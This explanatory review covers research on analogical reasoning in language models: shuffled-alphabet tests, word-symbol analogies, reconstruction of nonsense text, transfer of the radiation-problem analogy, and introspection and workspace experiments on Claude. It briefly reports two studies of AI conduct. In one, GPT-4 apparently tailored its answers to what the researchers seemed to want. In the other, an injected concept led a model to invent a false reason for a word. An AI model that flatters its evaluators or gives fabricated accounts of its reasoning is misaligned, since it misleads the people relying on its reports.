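|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet | f g h i → f g h j | u v w x → ? | u v w y |
| Shuffled alphabet | b f z t → b f z n | p d i c → ? | p d i s |
| Positions in either alphabet | 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10 | 21 22 23 24 → ? | 21 22 23 25 |

In every row, the last item advances one place. In the shuffled alphabet, *n* comes after *t* and *s* comes after *c*. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet would answer *p d i d*.

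### Where accuracy fell

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made the test more systematic. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and made up "alphabets" of symbols that aren't letters. More than 250 people attempted 14 problems each, and three OpenAI models attempted the same kinds of problem.

In some problems, the question differed from the example in further ways, such as using numbers instead of letters, doubling every letter or running backwards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of these added differences, averaged over the alphabets.

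| | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 36 | 32 | 26 |
| GPT-3 | 49 | 33 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 27 | 22 | 20 |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger, and worst with symbols. On the hardest problems, people and models did poorly whatever the alphabet, so people were clearly more robust than the models only on simple analogies. Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better on the simple problems than Webb and colleagues' undergraduates, so a model had to score higher on those problems to reach human level in the later study.

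The models did seem able to follow the order of the new alphabets. When Lewis and Mitchell asked for the next letter, GPT-4 was right almost every time, and it gave the correct previous letter in 97 percent of cases involving a moved letter.

They also altered the digit puzzles from the 2023 study. In one, the rows are 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 followed by a blank, and the answer is 5. GPT-4 solved 81 percent of the original puzzles and 79 percent of those with symbols in place of digits. But when the blank could be anywhere in the grid, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 48 percent, while people's rose from 72 to 77 percent. GPT-4 could still identify where the blank was. In story analogies, GPT-4 was right more often when the correct story came first.

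The result with symbols makes it unlikely that GPT-4 solved these puzzles by recalling familiar strings of digits. However, Lewis and Mitchell left out puzzles in which the digits rise or fall, because the symbols have no order. The remaining rules depend mostly on which items are the same, as ABA and ABB do. So GPT-4 could still apply rules about sameness when the symbols were new, but it did not apply rules about order well when the alphabet was new.

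Hidden states show a similar split. Yang and colleagues found heads that represent a pattern of sameness largely regardless of the tokens, whereas Opiełka and colleagues found no head that responded similarly to *next* across tasks. Those experiments used Llama models, so the match with GPT-4 is only suggestive. The effect of moving the blank also resembles how function vectors depend on format. These results are evidence against a single general mechanism that handles any relation in any layout, at least in these models, but they are compatible with narrower mechanisms that are abstract in some respects.

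### Whether the difficulty is counting

In response, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet also tests precise counting, a known weakness of language models, because a solver has to convert the letters into positions. GPT-4 solved 21.7 percent of their shuffled problems. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, but its accuracy was 22.5 percent when it was told not to run code. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing before it answered helped somewhat, but people still did better.

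Without being told to, GPT-4 used code to find each letter's position in the problems' reordered alphabet. In one problem, *q a h v* becomes *q a h m*. The code turned these strings into 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17, counting from zero. GPT-4 inferred that the last letter moves forward two places, and correctly changed *k w b f* to *k w b t*. Hodel and West had published the problems before GPT-4's training data ended, but the model did almost as well with a new alphabet, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

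Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting, because a person can see that *s* comes after *c* in the reordered alphabet without knowing that *c* is the 24th letter. This seems right for steps of one place. The prompt contains the alphabet, so an induction head could in principle supply the *s*.

But a solver first has to work out the relation from the example's two letters, *t* and *n*, whereas Lewis and Mitchell's check names the relation and asks for the letter. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8 percent of the time, although the intervals ranged from −2 to 2. Stating an interval as a number may be harder than using it, so this figure could understate how often GPT-4 recognized the interval. Still, GPT-4 seems to have been much better at applying "next" than at recognizing it.

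Whether that is a failure of analogy depends on which parts of the task count as analogy. Webb and colleagues regard finding the interval as an auxiliary task that prepares the input, while Chalmers, French and Hofstadter regard working out how to describe the letters as a central part of making the analogy. The two sides agree on much of the data.

The errors in Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint give some support to both sides. With code, GPT-4 got 50 of 120 problems wrong. Nine of these errors were on problems that extend a sequence by a step of two. GPT-4 used a step of one without checking it with code, which fits the counting explanation. But 34 of the errors were on the 40 problems that required sorting or restoring a misplaced letter. GPT-4 got 80 percent of the other 80 problems right. So, as Lewis and Mitchell point out, code helped most when the problem became a simple pattern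 of numbers.

These results show that GPT-4 could solve analogies that did not closely resemble its training data. They do not show that it represented "next" independently of the alphabet, because the code turned an unfamiliar sequence of letters into a familiar sequence of numbers. Webb and colleagues call this re-representation and consider it arguably human-like, since people also solve new problems by mapping them onto familiar ones. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* instead interprets the drop in performance without code as a sign of trouble with re-representation, retrieval and abstraction.

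### What later models add

All these scores are out of date, because the models are from 2022 to early 2024. Newer systems often reason at length before answering and can run code, both of which Lewis and Mitchell deliberately excluded from their tests.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports tests of two open models, one Qwen and one Gemma, on three-letter problems in the ordinary alphabet. After two examples, both models largely solved problems in which the last letter moves forward. They had more trouble when the first letter moves back, as in *b c d* → *a c d*. The Gemma model got the changed letter right only 23.6 percent of the time but the unchanged last letter right every time, a difference that a score for whole answers would hide. The model had evidently identified which letters to copy but could not reliably produce the preceding letter.

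*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reports that children and adults easily transferred analogy solving to unfamiliar domains, while the language models tested did not. But the mid-2025 proprietary models that Pinier and colleagues tested were almost perfect on longer patterns of repetition. The strongest 2026 models seem to have no published scores on Lewis and Mitchell's shuffled alphabets, so GPT-4's results are a poor guide to what those models can do.

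### From words to symbols

Letter strings have little meaning, so they can't show whether a model can find structure in concepts and apply it to unfamiliar material. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, tested this with problems that pair words with symbols:

```
square      C C C
rectangle   c c c
circle      C C
oval        ?
```

The answer is *c c*, because an oval is related to a circle as a rectangle is to a square. On problems like this, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 405B did not do significantly worse than the human participants, mostly students at Brown University. The groups were small, with 18 people answering four questions each in this version, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

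The answer is also easy to guess from the symbols without the words, so Musker and colleagues changed one feature of the problems at a time. The percentages below are approximate.

| Version | People | Claude 3 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols only, with no words | 90 | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| Last word unrelated to the others | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Answer depends on the words | 70 | 70 | 35 | 35 |

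In the last version, *torso* goes with *V*, *shirt* with *V # V*, and *head* with *M*. Other lines show the symbols for *pants*, *glove* and *foot*. Completing the line for *hat* with the right answer, *M # M*, requires recognizing that a hat covers a head as a shirt covers a torso. Someone who looked only at the symbols would have four reasonable choices and be right 25 percent of the time, so Claude 3's score is good evidence that it used the relation between the words. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did only slightly better than such guessing.

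People and models differed most clearly in two other versions. When every word was random, such as *banana* and *fireplace*, people scored about 15 percentage points lower than on the standard version, apparently because they noticed that the words were useless and completed the symbol pattern instead. Claude 3 dropped about 50 points and GPT-4 about 60, even though both did well when the words were absent. People also made many more errors when only the last word was unrelated, so they too relied on the words when the words seemed to form a pattern.

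A mechanism that treated the words as interchangeable variables should have done about as well with random words as with related ones. The meanings of the words must therefore affect how these models complete the pattern. This is consistent with the evidence for symbol abstraction heads, whose outputs still carry some information about the tokens, but it suggests that these heads do not work alone when the tokens have meanings.

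In the other version, Musker and colleagues changed the order of the lines, such as putting *rectangle* first, then *circle*, then *square*. All three models did much worse, while people did about as well as before. This strengthens the suspicion, raised by the ABA experiments, that what looks like a variable may partly be a position in a list. But adding an irrelevant line, such as *pillow* with its own symbols, lowered scores by about 25 points for both people and all three models.

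A second set of problems depends on the properties of individual things:

```
horse     * * * *
cat       * * * *
ant       ! ! ! ! ! !
chicken   ! !
human     ?
```

The symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal, and the number of symbols gives its number of legs, so the answer for a human is two asterisks. Copying the symbols of the most similar animal would fail, because a human is a mammal like a horse but has two legs like a chicken.

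Claude 3 did not differ significantly from people in any of the four versions of this task. GPT-4 matched or beat people when only categories mattered, but was right 20 to 30 percent of the time when it also had to produce the right number of symbols. Musker and colleagues attribute this to poor counting, as Webb and colleagues did for letter strings. But poor counting does not explain why the order of the lines or a set of random words matters. Musker and colleagues conclude that models may be competent at analogy and still solve such problems differently from people.

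### Text without its content words

The nonsense-word experiment by Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas removed more of the content. They replaced the content words of a passage with nonsense words, leaving only the word order, small words such as "if" and "the", endings such as *-ed*, some numbers, and the repetition of the same nonsense word wherever the original word recurred.

One passage is about the priority of US federal law over state law. Its example is Massachusetts, which required extra information on hearing aid labels until federal courts stopped it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal principle, the conflict and the courts' intervention from the nonsense version, but changed the hearing aids to cigarettes.

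This passage comes from the supplement to a published paper, so it may have been in the model's training data. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas note that no model recovered the hearing aids, which suggests that the models reconstructed the passage rather than recalled it. The evidence is less clear in a harder version, where the word BLANK replaced every content word. Gemini 3 Pro again recovered most of the argument, but it also named Massachusetts. Nothing in the blanked text distinguishes Massachusetts from other states, so the name must have come from something the model learned in training, either this text or a similar legal case.

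To rule out recognition, the researchers also used texts the models could not have seen, including a sports article on the day it appeared, a Reddit post from a few days earlier and unpublished student papers. In the sports article, an American football player had "88 receptions for 884 yards". The nonsense version kept the two numbers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the phrase exactly. It also recovered a one-year contract extension for 12 million dollars. But "seven years of relative mediocrity" became "earlier seasons of steady growth", which removes the reason for the writer's doubts about the deal. The model recovered the topic and many familiar phrases, but not the argument that connected them.

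With the Reddit post, by contrast, OpenAI's o3 got the topic wrong but most of the events and their order right. The original poster had bought Dutch breakfast bacon, which was on sale beside the sandwich meats, and tried some at home. After translating the label, the poster wanted to know if it was safe to eat raw, and had found only conflicting answers. In o3's version, somebody buys the flavouring MSG because it is beside other seasonings, tastes it at home, reads the label, searches for advice and finds that sources disagree about whether to eat it. The original and the reconstruction are therefore close to a far analogy. When the researchers put the word "Netherlands" back, o3 wrote about Dutch smoked beef.

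This is some of the better behavioural evidence that a model can use the structure of a whole story, because the text was new and had almost no content words, but it is a single example. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also roughly scored 150 reconstructions by the similarity of their embeddings to those of the original passages. They show the scores in a chart without a table of values, and describe the full results as forthcoming. Embedding similarity also depends strongly on topic, so the post about MSG could score low and the football article high. Having people compare the events in each pair of texts would be a better measure.

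The results rule out simple lookup for the new texts. They also show that a model can get from grammar and repeated words to a plausible set of events, but not that it holds a separate representation of the plot. Thousands of small regularities, such as what usually follows "When we got", could together produce the same text. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas favour this kind of account, in which recovering the meaning depends on *not* separating content from process. That seems to conflict with the symbolic mechanism that Yang and colleagues describe, but a model could have both. Arbitrary tokens in an ABA pattern have no content for it to use, whereas a passage with English grammar has many clues about content.

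### Right answers from unintended rules

Every test so far counts an answer as right if it matches the one the researchers had in mind. This scoring can underestimate a model. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, then changing *i j k l* to *i j k e* follows a valid rule, "replace the last letter with *e*". In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) examined samples of wrong answers and found that such alternative rules accounted for 39 percent of people's errors, 22 percent of GPT-4's and 6 percent of GPT-3's. For GPT-4 with code, Webb and colleagues reported 46 percent in their preprint and 38 percent in the published paper, so by this measure code made GPT-4's errors more like people's.

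The same ambiguity can make a model look better than it is. In one of Webb and colleagues' problems with the shuffled alphabet, *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For the question *h r q a j*, sorting gives *j r q a h* and swapping gives *h a q r j*. If the question had been *j a q r h*, both rules would have given *j r q a h*, and a model that only swapped two positions would have been credited with sorting the letters by the shuffled alphabet.

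Mitchell's group tried to detect such cases by asking models to state their rule in words as well as give the answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which one grid of coloured squares changes into another and the answer is the final grid. Each puzzle is about a basic concept, such as inside and outside or same and different. The researchers judged each rule by hand, separating correct rules that captured the intended concept from those that only fitted the examples.

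Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest object, and the largest object is red in every example. "Keep the red object" fits the examples equally well. If the largest object in the test grid is also red, both rules give the same answer, though the rule the model states might show which one it followed.

The researchers applied the same standard to rules that people had written for the same puzzles. However, the earlier study collected these rules only for puzzles that people had solved, so the comparison is more informative about correct answers than about errors.

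The rules the models stated almost always matched the grids they produced, even when the grids were wrong. The rules are therefore useful for predicting how a model would treat a new grid, but a model could also find the answer another way and then write a rule that fits it. A test grid in which the largest object is blue would show whether the model's behaviour follows its stated rule. Researchers would have to change the model's internal states, as Yang and colleagues did with ABA and ABB, to find out which one carries the rule.

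## Whether models notice shared patterns without being asked

Most analogy tests make it clear, through the instructions or the layout of the prompt, that there is a pattern to complete. Good results on these tests therefore don't show whether a model notices a shared pattern without being asked, while it is doing something else. Psychologists have a well-known test for this in people, and researchers have tried versions of it on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

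### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Without help, 4 of 50 students (8 percent) found this solution.

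Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines but a small group would not. So he splits his army into small groups, which arrive by different roads at the same time. This is a far analogy, in which the fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays.

In the most relevant experiment, 27 students memorized the fortress story and two unrelated ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then tried to solve the radiation problem. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 (92 percent) solved the problem. Of the 15 who were not told this, 3 (20 percent) did. Two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the analogy. The two groups remembered the fortress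 story about equally well, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

Students did better when they memorized only the fortress story. Between 35 and 41 percent then solved the problem without a hint, and 76 percent had solved it by the end. Pedone et al. (2001) put typical solution rates at about 10 percent with no story, 30 percent with the fortress story but no hint, and roughly another 50 percent after a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) noted that spontaneous transfer is much more common when the two cases look alike.

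To compare solvers, one can calculate what share of the analogies they are able to use they also use unprompted. If $p_0$ is the success rate without any story, the share is

$$\frac{p_{\text{no hint}}-p_0}{p_{\text{hint}}-p_0}.$$

For the students who memorized three stories, this is (20 − 8)/(92 − 8), or about 14 percent. Most of them could match the two situations but did not think to. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) cites these results as evidence that people themselves transfer poorly.

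### The same test on language models

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the preprint of Webb, Holyoak and Lu's study of GPT-3, includes a small version of the experiment. GPT-3 did not propose the analogous solution to the radiation problem when the general's story appeared among distracting stories. After the hint from the 1980 study, it proposed that solution and correctly named the general's story as the source. This looks like the human pattern, but it is a single demonstration, and the radiation problem is so well known that its solution may have been in GPT-3's training data.

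Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, ran a larger test on GPT-4 and 199 students. GPT-4 and the students first summarized two stories. In one, a doctor treats a tumour with several weak beams. In the other, shipwrecked sailors praise dolphins for pushing them to safety, but the dolphins push people in all directions, and only those pushed towards land survive to tell the story.

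Each solver then got one of two problems. In the first, a coastal factory needs a steady flow of supplies that neither the roads nor the railway can carry alone, so the beam story applies. In the second, a company's voluntary training course seems to raise productivity, but productivity falls when the course becomes compulsory. The dolphin story applies here because the pilot results came only from those who chose to finish. The hint was that one of the stories could help.

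| Problem solved | Students, no hint | Students, hint | GPT-4, no hint | GPT-4, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 6.3% | 8.7% | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Training course | 20.3% | 37% | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

On the factory problem, GPT-4 resembled Gick and Holyoak's students. It could use the story but almost never did until told to. On the training problem it needed no hint, but it may have relied on what it had already learned about this kind of bias. Puranam and colleagues report no runs without the stories, so we can't tell whether the dolphin story helped.

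They also asked which story the solver had used. GPT-4 never credited either story without a hint, but with one it credited the right story in all 30 runs and the wrong one in 29. The hinted students credited the right story in 30 of 92 cases and the wrong one in 12, so their answers depended at least partly on which story fitted, while GPT-4's depended almost entirely on the hint.

Some of GPT-4's wrong analogies were based on surface similarity. For the factory by the sea, for example, it used the dolphin story to propose carrying goods by underwater drone. Puranam and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was trying to give the researchers what they seemed to want.

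### How to isolate unprompted noticing

Neither experiment on language models isolates unprompted noticing, because neither shows how much the analogous story helps when nobody mentions it. A better test would use many newly written problems, each preceded by one of the following:

- no text
- a surface distractor on the problem's topic
- a text that describes the solution in the same words but applies it to a different problem
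- an analogue on a different topic

Researchers would run every condition with and without a hint. Each text would be the analogue for one problem and the distractor for another, so an advantage for analogues over distractors could not come merely from some texts being clearer or more suggestive.

The third condition comes from another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments. In their parade story, the general again sends small groups down different roads, but to put on an impressive parade rather than to attack, and the paragraph describing his solution is almost identical to the one in the attack story. With a hint, 49 percent of students solved the radiation problem after the parade story, compared with 76 percent after the attack story. Much of a story's effect can therefore come from mentioning the idea of splitting up and converging. We could conclude that a model used the match between the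 two problems only if, without a hint, it did better after the analogue than in this condition.

Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to a fixed written solution, which would reveal an effect too small to change the model's answer. In a second version, they could test recall from training by training the model further on the stories and then posing the problems in a new prompt without them. This would be closer to the experiments on people, who had to remember the story.

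### When a model says that it sees a pattern

A model may remark that two ideas have the same shape. Such phrases are common in training text, so a model could produce one without having represented the shared structure. Anyone can check the remark by comparing the two texts, but it can be correct without being evidence of the model's internal states. GPT-4's claims about which story it had used show how easily such reports follow the wording of a prompt.

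Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by asking models about states that nothing in the text would reveal. The procedure for a word such as "dust" was as follows:

1. Record the model's hidden state after the request "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector for the concept.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one.
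3. Add the vector to the hidden states at one layer while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identifies the concept.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, though the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3 percent. If half of all trials contained an injection, a report of one would be right at least 87 percent of the time, which makes it fairly strong evidence in this setting. The lack of a report is almost no evidence against an injection, since it would only lower the chance of one from 50 to 44 percent.

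### Objections to the injection experiments

Lindsey tested whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes by injecting them during unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The number of yes answers did not rise. Lindsey also tested whether the vectors made the model more likely to mention the word, leading it to claim a detection so that it could do so. When Lindsey invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18 percent.

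The result depends heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. Injected states also did not occur in the models' training, so the rates may not apply to states that arise when a model reads a story. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model in the prompt that half of the trials are controls, and grades detection separately from naming the concept.

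Lindsey suggests that a simple mechanism, a detector for unusual activity in the model, might explain the detections. Such a detector would be of little use for noticing a shared plot, because a shared plot is not an anomaly. Lindsey also concedes that the experiments do not directly show an internal representation of "having a thought".

In another experiment, the model used an earlier internal state without being asked to examine its internal states. Lindsey replaced the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked if it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant to say it and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. A model's report can therefore depend on its internal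 state even when its explanation is false.

Researchers also disagree about what to call introspection. Comsa and Shanahan require a model to describe its own state accurately, with a causal link between the state and the description. Song and colleagues object that a model could meet this standard by reading its own earlier output, which an outsider could do just as well. They require a process more reliable than any available to an outsider using the same amount of computation. Lindsey finds this second definition more compelling. A model that correctly reports that two stories share a plot would usually not meet it, because an outsider can read both stories too.

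### Representations that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that a model's reports depend on. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a workspace that many brain processes can access.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later. For a state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, it averages the effect of small changes on the final hidden states at that token and later ones, $t'\ge t$, over 1,000 prompts:

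$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $W_U$ turns a final hidden state into scores for words, giving a ranked list of words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the lens shows "spider" while the model processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

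They call the part of a hidden state that consists of a few such directions its J-space component. For a typical concept, this component holds 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped in a different concept. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials when they swapped only the J-space component, and in 5 percent when they swapped only the rest of the hidden state at the same strength.

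Part of that difference follows from the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The same swaps had very different effects on different tasks, which is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so writing Spanish evidently depends on information about the language that lies outside the J-space.

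In another experiment, the model read the same passage after one of two questions. One asked for the next word, which had to be in the past tense, and the other asked when the events took place. The model predicted a suitable next word after the first question, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only after the second. The model had used the tense to predict the next word, but put it in a form it could report only when asked about the time of the events.

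Similarly, a model might use the plot of Anna's story to continue Alex's without having a representation of what the stories share that it could report. Asking about the parallel might then create such a representation, and a model that answered "no" could still have used the plot.

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 completed analogies much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 normally does, but its ability to pick the odd one out of a set hardly changed. So some comparisons seem to need J-space, the reportable part of the model's state, and others do not. In one case, the lens showed a shared category emerging as the model read a list of animals. Related words such as "whale" and "ocean" appeared after "shark", and after eight animals the lens showed mostly words for animals. Each animal belongs to that category on its own, so this example doesn't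 show the model representing a relation between parts of a text.

The lens also captures relations poorly because it works with single tokens. No single token means "a stranger returned it", and a list containing "stranger" and "return" would not show who returned what to whom. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is incomplete and that the model lacks some features of the brain's proposed workspace, including loops that send information back. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) is a commentary on the findings by Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory. They discussed the findings with Lindsey before publication, and their questions led to some changes in the work, so the commentary is not a fully independent check.

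### What a report would need in order to count

For a report of a shared pattern to be evidence of an internal state, it must vary with a measurement of that state that does not itself rely on the report. The injection experiments meet this requirement for single words. For Anna's and Alex's stories, a test could work like this:

1. Train a probe on other stories, with other topics, to tell whether the owner or somebody else finds the lost item.
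2. Give the model both stories, and only then ask whether they have anything in common. The hidden states for the stories cannot depend on a question that comes after them.
3. Keep the text the same, but change the state for Alex's story from "somebody else found it" to "the owner found it". If the report depends on the state, the model should less often say that the stories share a plot.
4. Change the state for the lost item from a ring to a watch, as a control. The report about the plot should stay the same.
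5. Repeat the test with pairs that share only a topic, to measure false alarms.

In Gurnee and colleagues' test with two questions, the question came before the passage, so it could affect how the model processed the passage. If the question comes last, the probe can show whether the information about the plot was present before the model read the question. Step 3 would then show whether the model's report depends on that information. Neither would show that the model had used the information before the question. That requires a behavioural test, such as the one with analogues and distractors.

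Models might well succeed less than 20 percent of the time with plots, since Lindsey leaves open whether they can recognize injected states more complex than single concepts, such as whole propositions.

Whether a model experiences anything when it notices a pattern is a separate question. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and Hugging Face's article on their work concludes that it does not show whether Claude has any. Removing J-space directions made Claude describe its own processing in more mechanical language, with fewer words about feeling. But it had the same effect when Claude described a person opening a letter from somebody they had not heard from in years, so the loss of such words is little evidence about whether Claude itself feels anything.
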